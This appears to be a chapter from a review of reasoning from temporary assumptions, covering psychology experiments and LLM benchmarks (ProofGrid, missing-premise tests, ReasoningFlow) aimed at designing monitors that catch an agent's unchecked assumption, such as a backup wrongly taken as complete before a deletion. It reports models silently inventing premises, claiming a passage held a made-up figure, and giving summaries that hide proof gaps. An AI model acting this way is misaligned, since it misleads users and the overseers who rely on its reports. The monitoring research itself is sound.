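Many experiments on suppositions use puzzles about an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Rips introduced these puzzles to psychology in 1989, borrowing them from the logician Raymond Smullyan. In one example from Elqayam, an islander says, "Either I am a knave or my friend here is a knight."

To solve it, suppose that the speaker is a knave. Then the first half of the statement is true, so the whole statement is true (taking "or" to allow both). But knaves never say anything true, so the speaker must be a knight. The statement is therefore true, and since its first half is false, the friend must also be a knight. This conclusion doesn't depend on the supposition, so it can be stated without an "if".

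Rips explained performance on these puzzles by adding four rules about knights and knaves to the mental rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if". In this account, solvers work through the consequences of each supposition in full, and they should be slower and less accurate when the proof is longer or uses less accessible rules.

Johnson-Laird and Byrne objected that following every supposition to the end would overload most people's memory. They argued that solvers look for short cuts, and showed from Rips's data that puzzles with a short cut were easier than those without. According to Elqayam, all later research on these puzzles up to 2005 used the mental-model approach.

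In three further experiments, reported in *Reasoning strategies for suppositional deductions*, Byrne and Handley (1997) found that people reason backwards as well as forwards to avoid examining every alternative, and that thinking of suppositions is part of what makes the puzzles difficult. Yet the puzzles became no easier when solvers no longer had to suppose one individual's status. People became faster and more accurate with practice, even without being told whether their answers were right.

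The backward short cut is disputed. Schroyens (1997), in *Meta-Propositional Reasoning About the Truth or Falsity of Propositions*, reviewed experiments that controlled for some flaws in earlier ones and found little evidence for it. The review also found that people do not always examine every alternative to the hypothesis they start from. This second finding conflicts with Rips's account and matters more here than the dispute over short cuts. Suppose a solver assumes that the speaker is a knight, finds no contradiction and stops. The solver has shown only that the speaker could be a knight. Unless the knave alternative leads to a contradiction, "the speaker is a knight" is still an open assumption.

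Some of the difficulty comes from reasoning about truth and lies as well as from supposing. In *Reasoning from Suppositions*, Byrne, Handley and Johnson-Laird (1995) asked people whether a supposition was consistent with what two speakers had said. In one problem, Ann says that she and Beth are both telling the truth, and Beth says that Ann is telling the truth. Solvers had to decide whether Ann could be truthful and Beth a liar, which is impossible because Ann's statement would then be false. These problems were harder than problems with factual content, in which Ann says that she and Beth live in Dublin. It made no difference whether the speakers always lied or only sometimes did.

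### How often people choose to suppose something

In *Strategies and Tactics in Sentential Reasoning*, Yang, van der Henst and Johnson-Laird (2000) let people choose their own methods. In the first of four experiments, eight Princeton undergraduates each solved twelve problems, judging whether a conclusion followed from three or four premises about coloured marbles in a box. They used pencil and paper and thought aloud on video. The researchers sorted what the students said and drew into five strategies. Other researchers have since applied this classification to language models.

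| Strategy | What the person does | Share of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental models | draws a diagram of the possibilities and adds each premise to it | 34% |
| Chain | links conditionals from one part of the conclusion to the other | 25% |
| Supposition and step | follows the consequences of a supposition, or of a stated fact, one at a time | 21% |
| Compound | combines two complex statements into a new one | 19% |
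| Concatenation | joins the premises into one long statement and infers the conclusion from it | 0% |

One student solved a problem about marbles by following a supposition. The premises were that there is a pink marble if and only if there is a black one, that there is either a black or a gray one but not both, and that there is a gray one if and only if there is a blue one. The student had to decide whether "if not pink then blue" followed. The student began "Assuming we have no pink" and continued "There is no pink", "So there is no black", crossing out and circling the colours until reaching blue, and answered yes.

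The answer is correct, but only the opening words mark anything as a supposition. Every later line states something about the box as fact. A reviewer who saw only "There is blue" would have no reason to think it was conditional. The student also never wrote a discharging step, because the question already contained the "if". If the question had been "what is in the box?", the same lines would have led to an unsupported answer.

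The chain strategy avoids this problem by keeping an "if" in every line. For example, another student linked "if not pink then not green", "if not green then red" and "if red then white", and concluded "if not pink then white". This strategy resembles the rewriting used to prove the deduction theorem, and untrained people used it without prompting in about a quarter of cases. But they sometimes built the chain backwards. To prove "if A then D", they linked D to A, which proves "if D then A" instead.

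The figure of about a fifth is not a stable estimate of how often people reason from suppositions. In the second experiment, 20 students judged 36 problems, and step-by-step reasoning made up 56% of strategies when the premises left two possibilities open and 45% when they left three. Most of that reasoning must have begun with a supposition, because the typical problems of these kinds stated no plain fact to start from. In the third experiment, 24 students had to draw their own conclusions, and the comparable shares were only 22% and 25%.

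One explanation is that a proposed conclusion prompts people to make a supposition, as Rips's theory would suggest. Someone testing "if not pink then blue" can start by supposing that there is no pink marble, but someone asked "what follows?" has no obvious supposition to start from. However, the eight students in the first experiment made few suppositions even though they also had conclusions to test, so individual habits must matter too. The wording of the premises also had an effect. In the fourth experiment, students used diagrams of possibilities for 56% of problems stated with "or" but 23% of logically equivalent problems stated with "if".

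Students in the second experiment made more mistakes on problems with more possibilities. They gave wrong answers to 8% of the problems with one possibility, 15% of those with two and 20% of those with three. In the first experiment nobody gave a wrong answer, but Yang and colleagues note that some students were right for the wrong reasons, which a reviewer who checked only final answers would have missed.

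In the third experiment, one mistake introduced an unsupported claim without any supposition. The premises were that A holds if and only if B does, and that either B or C holds but not both. All eight students who joined the premises concluded that A holds if and only if "either B or C" does. But the second premise guarantees "either B or C", so this conclusion commits them to A. The premises leave A open, since C could hold while A and B are both false.

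### Accepting a supposition too easily

Someone can suppose something just to see where it leads and end up believing it. Schroyens, Schaeken and d'Ydewalle (1996) came close to testing this in *Meta-Propositional Reasoning with Knight-Knave Problems*. Before people solved a knights-and-knaves puzzle, the researchers gave some of them a hypothesis about the answer. A correct hypothesis led to more correct conclusions than no hypothesis, and an incorrect one led to fewer.

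The researchers then reworded the hypotheses so that people would not simply accept them, but the results were the same. They inferred that people were trying to verify whatever hypothesis they had. In a final experiment each person received two hypotheses, and the effect disappeared. People did equally well whether a problem came with accurate hypotheses, inaccurate ones or none.

An earlier experiment by Byrne and Handley did not find that incorrect hypotheses did harm, so the effect may depend on details of the task. The effect also concerns hypotheses that came from someone else, and people may be more or less critical of their own.

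If the effect is real, it matters for how a monitor presents a flag. The message "this conclusion depends on an unchecked backup" gives the reviewer a single hypothesis. A reviewer who sets out to verify it may agree with a false alarm, so false alarms could reduce accuracy as well as waste time. It might help to ask the reviewer to compare two readings, one in which the agent checked the backup and one in which it did not, though the experiment tested people solving puzzles, not reviewers.

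One possible explanation is that people briefly accept a statement as true in order to understand it, a view Peeters (2005) attributes to the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Richard Gerrig. People treat the statement as a starting hypothesis and give it up if something invalidates it. On this view, doubt takes an extra step, so people could go on accepting a supposition if nothing leads them to question it.

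People can give a definite answer without enough information when their suppositions meet no objection. A knight could truthfully say "I am a knight", and a knave could say it as a lie. Neither supposition leads to a contradiction, so the sentence doesn't show which the speaker is. Neither a knight nor a knave could say "I am a knave". Elqayam asked students to judge compound statements containing one of these sentences, in cases where the sentence left the truth of the whole undetermined. The students still answered "true" or "false" for 50% of the compounds containing "I am a knight", compared with 23% of those containing "I am a knave".

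Elqayam concludes that people notice the paradox in "I am a knave" but treat "I am a knight" as if it were true. Nobody had asked them to suppose that it was true, so this is only indirect evidence about suppositions. But it fits the finding that people do not always look for alternatives to their starting hypothesis. An unsupported assumption that happens to be consistent produces no contradiction to make people stop and reconsider. The assumption that a backup is complete, for example, usually produces none.

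People's existing beliefs can also make it harder to reason from a supposition. In a second experiment by Byrne and colleagues, people had to suppose that speakers were lying and draw inferences. They found this harder when the speakers were friends confiding in each other than when they were business rivals advertising products or computers printing out details of their programs. Similarly, someone who trusts a company's backup system may find it hard to work out what would follow if the backup had failed.

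### Noticing a condition that nobody stated

Experiments on "if" also show how people respond to missing conditions. Suppose that if a man went fishing, he had fish for supper, and that he did go fishing. Most readers conclude that he had fish for supper. Johnson-Laird describes an experiment in which Byrne added a second conditional, that if he caught some fish, he had fish for supper. People then became less willing to draw the conclusion, although it still follows logically from the original premises.

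Psychologists disagree about the reason. Byrne took the result as evidence against a mental rule for inferring B from "if A then B" and A. Guy Politzer and Braine replied that the extra sentence makes the first conditional false, in which case people are right not to use it. Byrne then found the same effect even when people considered the first conditional just as believable as before.

The practical result for a reviewer is the same on either explanation. Pointing out that fishing and catching fish are different things, as the extra sentence does, is enough to make people reconsider, even without a statement that the man caught nothing. A flag could do the same for "the backup job finished, so the backup is complete" by pointing out that the disk might have run out of space, without having to show that it did.

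Other experiments found that people draw fewer such conclusions when they know of something that could prevent the result even when the "if" clause is true. This is reasonable, and it supports the earlier point that noticing a gap takes knowledge of the subject. In Byrne's experiment the researcher supplied the missing condition, so the result shows that people respond to a hint, which is easier than thinking of the condition unaided.

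### From short puzzles to long reasoning

These experiments are good for comparing conditions. When the same people make more mistakes on puzzles with three possibilities than on puzzles with one, the number of possibilities is a plausible cause. The error rates do not generalize to other settings, because researchers choose how hard the problems are. Yang and colleagues, for example, chose problems that would take some time but produce few errors.

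A marble puzzle also lacks much of what makes long reasoning difficult. It states every premise, so solvers don't have to decide what to assume, and it is short enough to fit on one sheet of paper. None of these experiments asked people to make a supposition, spend an hour on something else and then use a result that depended on it. I expect people would do worse at that, because they remember lines under a supposition less well even in short proofs. But people doing long work can also keep notes, consult colleagues and return to a problem the next day, which may help.

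Thinking aloud has limits as well. Yang and colleagues could classify nearly everything their students said and drew, but they could not tell from the recordings what mental processes lay behind each step. Speaking and drawing may also have made the students more careful than they would have been in silence.

The puzzles also give people no way to check a supposition except by reasoning. Nobody can open the box to look for a pink marble or ask the islanders for proof of their status. But an agent with a doubtful backup, or an engineer reviewing its work, can inspect the backup. The puzzles therefore cannot show whether people know when to stop reasoning and go and look.

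## Tests of language models on proofs that need temporary assumptions

Researchers who write their own test problems know which assumptions a correct answer may use, so they can tell exactly when a language model has relied on something else. In such tests, the strongest models of early 2026 made almost no mistakes when writing short proofs with temporary assumptions, but they did much worse at checking long ones. When a problem lacked a premise it needed, many models made one up without saying so.

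### Two early studies

Saparov, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, PaLM, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 in *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models*. Each prompt contained eight worked proofs followed by a new problem. The problems used invented words such as "wumpus", so models could not use facts about real animals to answer. A program translated each sentence of a model's proof into logic and checked whether it followed from earlier ones.

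Most models used the rule a new problem required reasonably well when the worked proofs demonstrated it. When the examples left that rule out, the models could still manage simple rules, such as joining two statements with "and", but none could properly argue by cases or by contradiction. GPT-3.5 solved some contradiction problems, but it used modus tollens, a one-step rule that requires no temporary assumption.

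One of GPT-3.5's errors closely resembles the faulty backup report. The premises implied that Max was a tumpus, a rompus or a lempus, and the model had to prove that Max was a gorpus. A correct proof supposes each of the three in turn, but GPT-3.5 wrote "Max is a tumpus" as a plain fact and continued from there. In another problem, it had to prove that Polly was not a lempus, which called for a supposition. Instead, it misquoted a premise, changing "not a lorpus" to "not a lempus", which gave the conclusion directly.

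In *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, Mondorf and Plank (2024) gave five small open models the twelve marble problems that the Princeton students had solved. Each model tried each problem five times. Two annotators read all 300 responses and recorded the strategy, whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning was logically valid.

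| Model | Suppositions as share of strategies | Correct answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 55% | 45% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38% | 55% | 25% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 47% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| Llama 2 70B | 42% | 57% | 32% |

Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, because half of the proposed conclusions followed from the premises. The models relied on suppositions more than the students did, but often used them badly. Some drew one or two inferences from a supposition and then concluded that the question had no definite answer. Others tried to prove "A or B but not both" by supposing A and ruling out B, without considering the case where A is false.

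Newer models replaced all nine of these long ago, so the scores don't measure current systems. The gap between correct answers and valid reasoning is still a good reason to examine the proof itself. Later tests do this more thoroughly.

### A language that keeps track of suppositions

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks. Most tasks use NDL, a natural-deduction language simple enough to explain in the prompt. The proof below adapts one of the paper's examples to the backup. B means "the backup is complete", M means "a second server holds the records" and S means "deletion is safe". The symbol `~` means "not", `|` means "or" and `==>` means "if ... then".

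```
assert premise-1 := (B ==> S)
assert premise-2 := (~B ==> M)
assert premise-3 := (M ==> S)

(B | ~B) BY ex-middle on B;
assume B {
  S BY mp on premise-1, B
};
assume (~B) {
  M BY mp on premise-2, (~B);
  S BY mp on premise-3, M
};
S BY cases on (B | ~B), (B ==> S), (~B ==> S)
```

The proof checker keeps a list, called the assumption base, of everything the proof may use at the current point. The list starts with the three premises. When the checker reaches `assume B`, it adds B and then S. At the closing brace, it removes both and adds B ==> S. It treats the second supposition the same way, and the list then contains enough for the last line to conclude S without an "if".

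If the proof had instead used S immediately after the first closing brace, the checker would have reported that S was not in the assumption base. The backup agent made the same mistake. Like Jaśkowski's boxes, an assumption base shows which assumptions a line may use, whether or not the line uses them.

### Scores of the newest models

The table gives results for the three newest models that attempted all five of these tasks.

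| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a proof | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Restore hidden parts of a proof | 98% | 90% | 89% |
| Check a short proof and find its first error | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Check a long proof with nested suppositions | 48% | 64% | 65% |
| Write a proof in a system without suppositions | 71% | 39% | 14% |

Half of the 400 problems in the first task have no premises and a conditional as the goal. A model will normally suppose the "if" part, derive the "then" part and discharge the supposition. The scores show that the best models can do this reliably when the proof is short. Weaker models could not, and GPT-4o solved only 15%.

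The scores for writing and restoring proofs come from a lenient checker. It repairs formatting and accepts small errors, such as naming the rule for the left half of an "and" when the step needs the right half. It still rejects a conclusion that doesn't follow from the assumption base. Under a strict checker, the three models' scores for writing proofs fall to 92%, 84% and 93%.

The restoring task hides between 30% and 90% of a proof's rules, conclusions and suppositions. In the backup proof, for instance, a model could use the B ==> S in the last line to recover a hidden B after the first `assume`. A monitor has a similar job when a trace leaves out a supposition, though ordinary prose gives fewer clues.

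The system without suppositions is an axiom system of the kind logicians used in the 1920s. Its problems are shorter on average than those in the first task, yet models score far lower on them. This suggests that temporary assumptions make proofs easier for models to find, though the system also lacks most of NDL's other rules.

The worst result for anyone who wants to use a model as a monitor came from the long proofs. The 50 proofs were between 720 and 987 lines long and contained about 215 suppositions on average, typically nested five or six deep. The researchers put one error into each of nine proofs and left the other 41 correct. They tested only the four strongest models on this task, including GPT-5.4, which scored 44%.

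Many of the wrong verdicts were false alarms. On the simpler question of whether a proof contained any error, a model could have scored 82% by always answering no. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69%, which means about 15 wrong verdicts. Only nine proofs contained errors, so it must have rejected at least six correct ones. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.4, which scored 48%, rejected at least 17.

The number of lines may not be the main difficulty. In another checking task, the leading models' accuracy barely fell as proofs grew to a few hundred lines, but those proofs had no nested suppositions. Since the nested proofs were also longer, the comparison can't show how much of the difficulty came from nesting. Each score on the 50 long proofs also has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

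### Mistakes about assumptions

When a strong model's proof failed even under the lenient checker, the first error was usually logical rather than syntactic. The clearest example of a logical error is using a statement that is not in the assumption base.

In one test, GPT-5 had to prove "A and C" from four premises. The harder part is proving A, which a person would probably do by contradiction. GPT-5 planned mainly how to get from A to C. To get A, it took the premise "not C, or A" and argued by cases, but in the "not C" case it claimed A without proving it. The checker rejected the proof because A was not in the assumption base. In its English summary, GPT-5 wrote only that an argument by cases would yield A, so someone who read just the summary would not have seen the gap.

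Other models opened a supposition and left its block empty except for a comment that the details would come later. Some supposed a name, such as `A_and_B`, where the language requires a formula, so the proof never included the actual assumption. Others cited "premise-1" in problems that had no premises.

Mistral's Magistral derived a contradiction from C and "not C", wrote in a comment that C was "not directly available here", and continued the proof. A monitor could catch a comment like this without checking the proof's logic.

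Models also made mistakes about assumptions when they checked proofs. GPT-4.1 rejected a correct step of the form "A, therefore B or A". Its stated reason was that the proof had not established B, which the step does not require. It then went back and forth for several paragraphs while describing the supposed error, and concluded that the proof was correct.

False alarms often came with long explanations. DeepSeek-V3's descriptions of errors averaged 281 characters when it was right and 424 when it had rejected a correct proof. A monitor's developers could treat a long explanation as an easily checked sign that a flag is wrong. However, the difference was statistically reliable only for some of the weaker models, because the strongest ones raised too few false alarms on short proofs to measure it.

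### Using a model to check itself

A model can also apply different standards to different proofs. GPT-5 correctly objected when one proof supposed a mere name, but accepted another that did the same. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability and propose an Epistemic Stability Index to measure how closely a model's judgements in one task agree with those in another.

They had each model write 300 proofs in a variant of NDL in which a line simply says that one statement follows from certain others. They then took each step out of its proof and asked the same model whether the inference was correct. A proof counts as inconsistent if the model rejects at least one of its own steps. If *r* is the share of inconsistent proofs, the index with their default setting is

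1 − log(1 + 5*r*) / log 6

The index equals 1 if no proof is inconsistent and 0 if all of them are. Among nine leading models, GPT-5.2 had the highest index, at 0.62, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.61. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.48, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were lowest, at 0.27.

The index is not a probability, because its logarithm deliberately exaggerates small amounts of inconsistency. Arkoudas and Batzoglou nevertheless read it as one, and conclude that a proof by GPT-5.2 has a nearly 40% chance of being inconsistent. Solving the formula for *r* gives lower rates of about 20% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 31% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% for the two lowest-ranked models. Contradicting one proof in five is still a lot.

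The index is more useful for judging self-checks when it covers only incorrect proofs. On this version, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.14 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.38. If the same setting applies, Gemini rejected a step in about 73% of its own faulty proofs and GPT-5.2 did so in about 41%. Asking a model to reconsider its steps one at a time can therefore uncover many of its mistakes, but not those it makes consistently. A different model or a proof checker would be more useful for finding those.

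Checking each step separately, even perfectly, would miss the open assumption in the backup agent's argument, because every step is valid. A self-check must also test whether the argument can use each statement unconditionally at that point. A program can check this for NDL proofs because the braces show where each supposition ends.

There is little evidence that models are lenient towards their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 91% of its own proofs and 89% of those by OpenAI's o3. The rate at which o3 accepted faulty proofs was 33 percentage points higher for its own proofs than for Gemini's, but the sample was small enough for this to be chance.

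A model's skill at writing proofs is a poor guide to how well it checks them. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2 at restoring and completing proofs but scored 20 points lower on the long checking task. Developers choosing a model as a monitor should therefore test how well it checks proofs.

### Missing and false premises

ProofGrid's writing problems supply every premise that a proof needs. Other tests remove a premise to see whether the model detects the gap. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, built a benchmark of 274 such problems by altering ones that had a definite answer. In one, a student named Olivia scores 29 in a ten-problem contest, and the question is how many problems she got right. The altered version leaves out the points for right and wrong answers, which the original gave. A model that answers with a number must have made up the scoring rule,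 or perhaps memorized it from the original problem.

GPT-5 sorted the responses into five kinds, each with a score:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Fills the gap silently and gives a definite answer | 0 |
| Gives a definite answer but states the assumption | 25 |
| Declines to answer | 50 |
| Gives a formula that contains the unknown quantity | 75 |
| Asks for the missing premise | 100 |

GPT-5 had the highest average, at 20.07, and the other models scored between about 4 and 12. The averages also limit how often a model can have silently filled the gap, because every other response earns at least 25 points. DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 6.20, must have done so in at least three-quarters of the problems, and Llama 3.3 70B, which averaged 4.11, in at least 84%. GPT-5 could have done so in anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

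The scale rates a response that states an assumption as poor, and the researchers' training method penalizes it. But for a monitor, a stated assumption is much better than an unstated one. A user who reads "assuming five points for each right answer" knows what to check, and the answer is close to a conditional conclusion.

Training that rewards only correct final answers may encourage silent guessing. Such training reduced Qwen3-14B's score on the benchmark from 29.20 to 5.29, while its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 88% to 95%. The researchers had first trained the model on their own synthetic data, so part of the drop may be the loss of habits it had just learned. Llama 3.1 8B was trained without that first stage, and its benchmark score rose from 3.28 to 6.18.

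When Tong and colleagues instead included problems with missing premises and rewarded the better responses, Qwen3-14B reached 57.20 on the benchmark. This training also lowered its accuracy on the school problems, which had no missing premises, to 91%.

Models do better when told to say if they don't know an answer. On another set of unanswerable problems, Qwen3-8B, trained only for correct answers, averaged 8.84 on the five-part scale, which means it acknowledged the gap in at most 35% of cases. When it was also instructed to reply "I don't know" if it did not know, its success rate was 74%. This resembles the ProofGrid result that models reject some of their own errors when asked about them directly. But a monitor that prompts a model with "Is anything missing?" would also need testing on problems with nothing missing, to measure its false alarm rate.

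A made-up premise can stop a model from objecting that a question lacks needed information. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives an example that asks for the total in dollars for 14 items with no stated price. The model replied that the total could not be determined when the question began with the irrelevant remark that Jones was born in Ohio, but it answered $42 without comment when the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3".

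The second answer is defensible, because "given that" can introduce a supposition, and the total is $42 if the price is $3. Some answers to questions about a written passage are harder to defend, because the models said that the passage contained the made-up figure. A reader would mistake the supposition for a sourced fact and would have to check the passage to discover the error.

A model may also identify a missing condition and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore measures separately how often responses identify the missing condition and how often the model abstains, including by asking for clarification. A monitor could catch some of these cases by comparing the trace with the final answer.

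Multiple-choice tests give less information. *RealFin* (2026) removes a necessary premise from questions about finance and replaces the original correct option with "none of the above". Models often chose a specific option anyway. *RealFin* interprets this as filling the gap with a default assumption, but the models may have guessed, and their answers would look the same either way.

### From synthetic problems to open-ended work

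The main advantage of synthetic proofs is that it is always clear whether a statement was available at a given line. The near-perfect scores on short proofs show that the best models can apply the rules for discharging assumptions. If one of these models reports "deletion is safe" when it has shown only "if the backup is complete, deletion is safe", it probably lost track of the assumption or never identified it as one, rather than failing to understand what an assumption is.

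The tests are weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work. NDL, unlike prose, requires a model to write `assume` and mark where the supposition ends, which may itself prevent mistakes. On the other hand, the letters in ProofGrid mean nothing, so a model can't use its knowledge to notice that an assumption is implausible. An agent that knows how backups fail might question B, which it couldn't do if B were only a letter. The scores could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to its reasoning about real servers.

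The missing-premise problems are artificial in a different way. The researchers chose each gap because it prevents a definite answer. Real requests leave out many details, and the user often wants a sensible default. An agent that asked about every missing detail would be tiresome, but it would score well on these tests. The tests also end when the model asks its question. An agent can often find the answer itself, and a high score for asking whether the backup is complete would not show that the agent would check.

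## Studies of the assumptions in models' written reasoning

In ordinary work, unlike in ProofGrid, models write freely, so researchers have to find the assumptions in the text. The most detailed study so far suggests that a trace contains about five explicitly marked assumptions on average, that models make many of these while searching through options, and that most mistakes in a long trace don't affect its answer. A monitor could therefore ignore most assumptions if it could tell which steps the answer depends on.

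### Labelling traces as graphs

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, collected 1,260 traces from five models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and debate topics. The set included three reasoning models, which write long traces before they answer (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B), and two non-reasoning models (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3). The researchers divided the traces into 247,700 steps, mostly single sentences, and turned each trace into a graph whose links run from earlier steps to later ones.

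Every step has one of eight labels. Most steps are labeled Reasoning, and other labels cover plans, remembered facts, conclusions and opinions on earlier steps, such as "This seems off". An Assumption is a premise that the text marks as not necessarily true, such as an uncertain figure, one of several cases to try, or something the model expects to refute. Steps that rely on an assumption are valid only if it is true. There are also 14 kinds of link. For example, `infer` links a premise to its result, and `attack` links a statement to one that contradicts it.

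In the backup example, "suppose the backup is complete" would be an Assumption. One `infer` link would connect it to "the company can restore every record", and a second would connect that statement to "deletion is safe". If the agent had written "the backup is complete" as a fact, the graph would contain no Assumption.

Lee and colleagues based their Assumption label partly on natural deduction, but none of their links marks a discharge. The graph therefore shows where a supposition begins and which steps depend on it, but not where it stops applying. They also write in their guide that a step still under an assumption is not a Conclusion, although Conclusion is the label for whatever the model gives as its answer. The backup agent's "deletion is safe" is still under an assumption and is also given as the answer, so the guide is unclear about how to label the very mistake that this kind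 of monitor should catch.

People can apply the labels consistently. Four of the researchers labelled 31 traces, with two people labelling each trace. Their agreement was 0.89 for steps and 0.92 for links, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But all four had helped design the scheme, and they worked from the same division into steps.

Language models labelled the rest, and they were much better at labelling steps than links. Against the human labels, the best models had F1 scores of 0.865 for steps and 0.646 for links. The F1 score combines the share of true labels that a model finds with the share of its labels that are true. After technical failures, the researchers used a cheaper model to label 289 traces, nearly a quarter of the total, and that model scored only 0.583 for links. When a person corrected the automatic labels in 30 traces, the score for links was 0.869, but people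 who start from a machine's labels tend to keep more of them than they would have chosen themselves.

### What the models did with their assumptions

Lee and colleagues searched the graphs for two patterns. In 161 places a later step directly attacked an assumption, as in a proof by contradiction. In 2,514 places one assumption led to another, which usually meant that the model was trying options one at a time. Together these patterns cover 41.9% of the assumptions.

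The other 58.1% are not necessarily faults, since they may include sensible approximations, assumptions the model checked later, and conditions it repeated in its answer. Some may also be proofs by contradiction that the search missed because it looked only for direct attacks and the refutation took several steps.

The search pattern also does not show that a model handled its assumptions properly. A model may suppose that a number is 4, then suppose that it is 6, find no contradiction in the second case and answer 6 without trying 8. Some people solving knights-and-knaves puzzles made the same mistake by stopping at the first hypothesis that seemed to work.

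Models also correct themselves often, which affects when a monitor should raise a flag. The traces averaged 19 checks of a recent step and six of a whole answer. Where a check led to an explicit correction, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. A monitor that raised a flag at the word "suppose" would often interrupt a model that was about to do the checking itself. If the model only answers questions, the monitor could wait until the trace ends, but with an agent it has to decide before each irreversible action.

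A model's comments on its own work could help show which assumptions to examine first. In the three reasoning models' mathematics and science traces, 78% of the steps that the model commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66% of those it was unsure about and 46% of those it criticized. An assumption that the model doubted but used anyway is therefore worth checking closely. The model's approval is weak evidence that a step is correct, because more than a fifth of the approved steps were wrong.

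### How many flags a monitor would raise

Two estimates put the average number of assumptions per trace between five and six. Assumptions make up 2.8% of all steps, which gives a total of about 6,900, or 5.5 per trace. If instead each of the 2,675 patterns accounts for one assumption, and the patterns cover 41.9% of assumptions, the total is about 6,400, or 5.1 per trace. The number varies widely between models and tasks. At a rate of 2.8%, QwQ-32B's mathematics traces, which average 456 steps, would contain about 13 assumptions each, and Qwen2.5-32B's debate traces, which average 29 steps, would contain fewer than one.

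A monitor that flagged every assumption outside the two patterns would raise about three flags per trace. Most of these would probably concern ideas the model had dropped, so a better monitor would flag an assumption only if a chain of links leads from it to the answer.

Lee and colleagues measured how often mistakes feed into the final answer, but not how often assumptions do. In the reasoning models' mathematics and science traces, 79.6% of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer and 14.4% fed into a wrong one. These figures give equal weight to each combination of model and subject. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%. If assumptions follow the same pattern, between 17% and 20% of them feed into the answer.

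| What the monitor flags | Flags per trace | Flags in 1,260 traces |
|---|---|---|
| Every marked assumption | 5.1–5.5 | 6,400–6,900 |
| Assumptions outside the two patterns | 2.9–3.2 | 3,700–4,000 |
| Assumptions outside the patterns that also lead to the answer | 0.5–0.7 | 640–820 |

Following the links would cut the number of flags by a factor of five or six. The last row is probably too low, though, because models often detect and abandon their mistakes, while an assumption that nothing in the trace challenges is more likely to survive into the answer. The reduction would also be smaller for models that explore less. In Qwen2.5-32B's traces, only 34% of mathematical errors and 39% of scientific ones went unused, so a similar filter might remove little more than a third of the flags.

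Nobody has counted how many of the remaining flags would be justified. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of these assumptions and record whether the model had checked each one, discharged it or stated it in the answer. The whole collection has fewer than a thousand candidates, so this would be manageable.

A monitor that follows links can raise false alarms even if every link is correct. When a model argues by cases, links run from both suppositions to the conclusion, although the conclusion no longer depends on either. The monitor would have to recognize for itself which steps discharge a supposition.

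Missing links cause the opposite problem. The researchers inspected 30 errors that the graphs showed as unused and found that three (10%) had fed into the answer through a link that the labeller missed. If that rate is typical, about 8% of all errors fed into the answer through missed links, in addition to the roughly 20% that the graphs showed as used. A monitor relying on these graphs would then miss more than a quarter of the errors that affected the answer. The sample is small, but it shows that a labeller can seem accurate overall and still miss many of the errors that a monitor is meant to find.

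When GPT-5.1 replaced the original labeller on DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, the share of errors that went unused barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors go unused therefore looks reliable, while claims about what the remaining errors do depend heavily on the labeller.

### Coherent traces with wrong answers

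In a larger study, *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to look for 28 features of reasoning in 192,212 traces from 18 models. To compare models with people, they also gave 30 problems to 15 of the models and to people, who produced 1,346 traces by thinking aloud. None of the 28 features is making or discharging an assumption, but several are relevant to whether a reader would notice an undischarged one.

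On the shared problems, people's correct traces scored 77% higher for logical coherence than their incorrect ones. The gap for models was less than a quarter as large, so a model's trace usually reads well whether or not its answer is right. The faulty backup argument is also coherent. A monitor should therefore not treat fluent, consistent prose as evidence that someone has checked the premises.

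A lack of checking was a better warning sign. The share of reasoning that models spent verifying individual steps was 71% lower in incorrect traces than in correct ones. Problems that are easy to check may also be easier to solve, so more checking might not have fixed the wrong answers. Models also checked their work much less on problems without a clear method or a single right answer, while people checked about as much as they did on other problems. People give agents many decisions of this kind, such as whether it is safe to delete something.

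Models also tended to start solving a problem before working out what it said. Their traces most often began by reasoning forward from the given facts, but on two kinds of problem that the researchers examined closely, the successful pattern began by picking out the relevant information. Starting too soon could plausibly lead a model to add a premise that the problem didn't state, but the study did not test this.

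### Settling on an answer early

An answer that a model adopts at the start and never tests is an open assumption. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by cutting traces off at eleven points, from beginning to end, and asking the model for its answer at each. If the answers gradually came to match the final one, the reasoning had probably contributed to it. If they matched from the start, the model had probably settled on its answer before it began to write.

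The researchers tested two models with 32 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Another model, o3-mini, counted the logical flaws in each trace.

| Questions | Flaws per trace, early commitment | Flaws per trace, gradual commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Law school admission test | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Graduate-level science | 2.78 | 2.50 |
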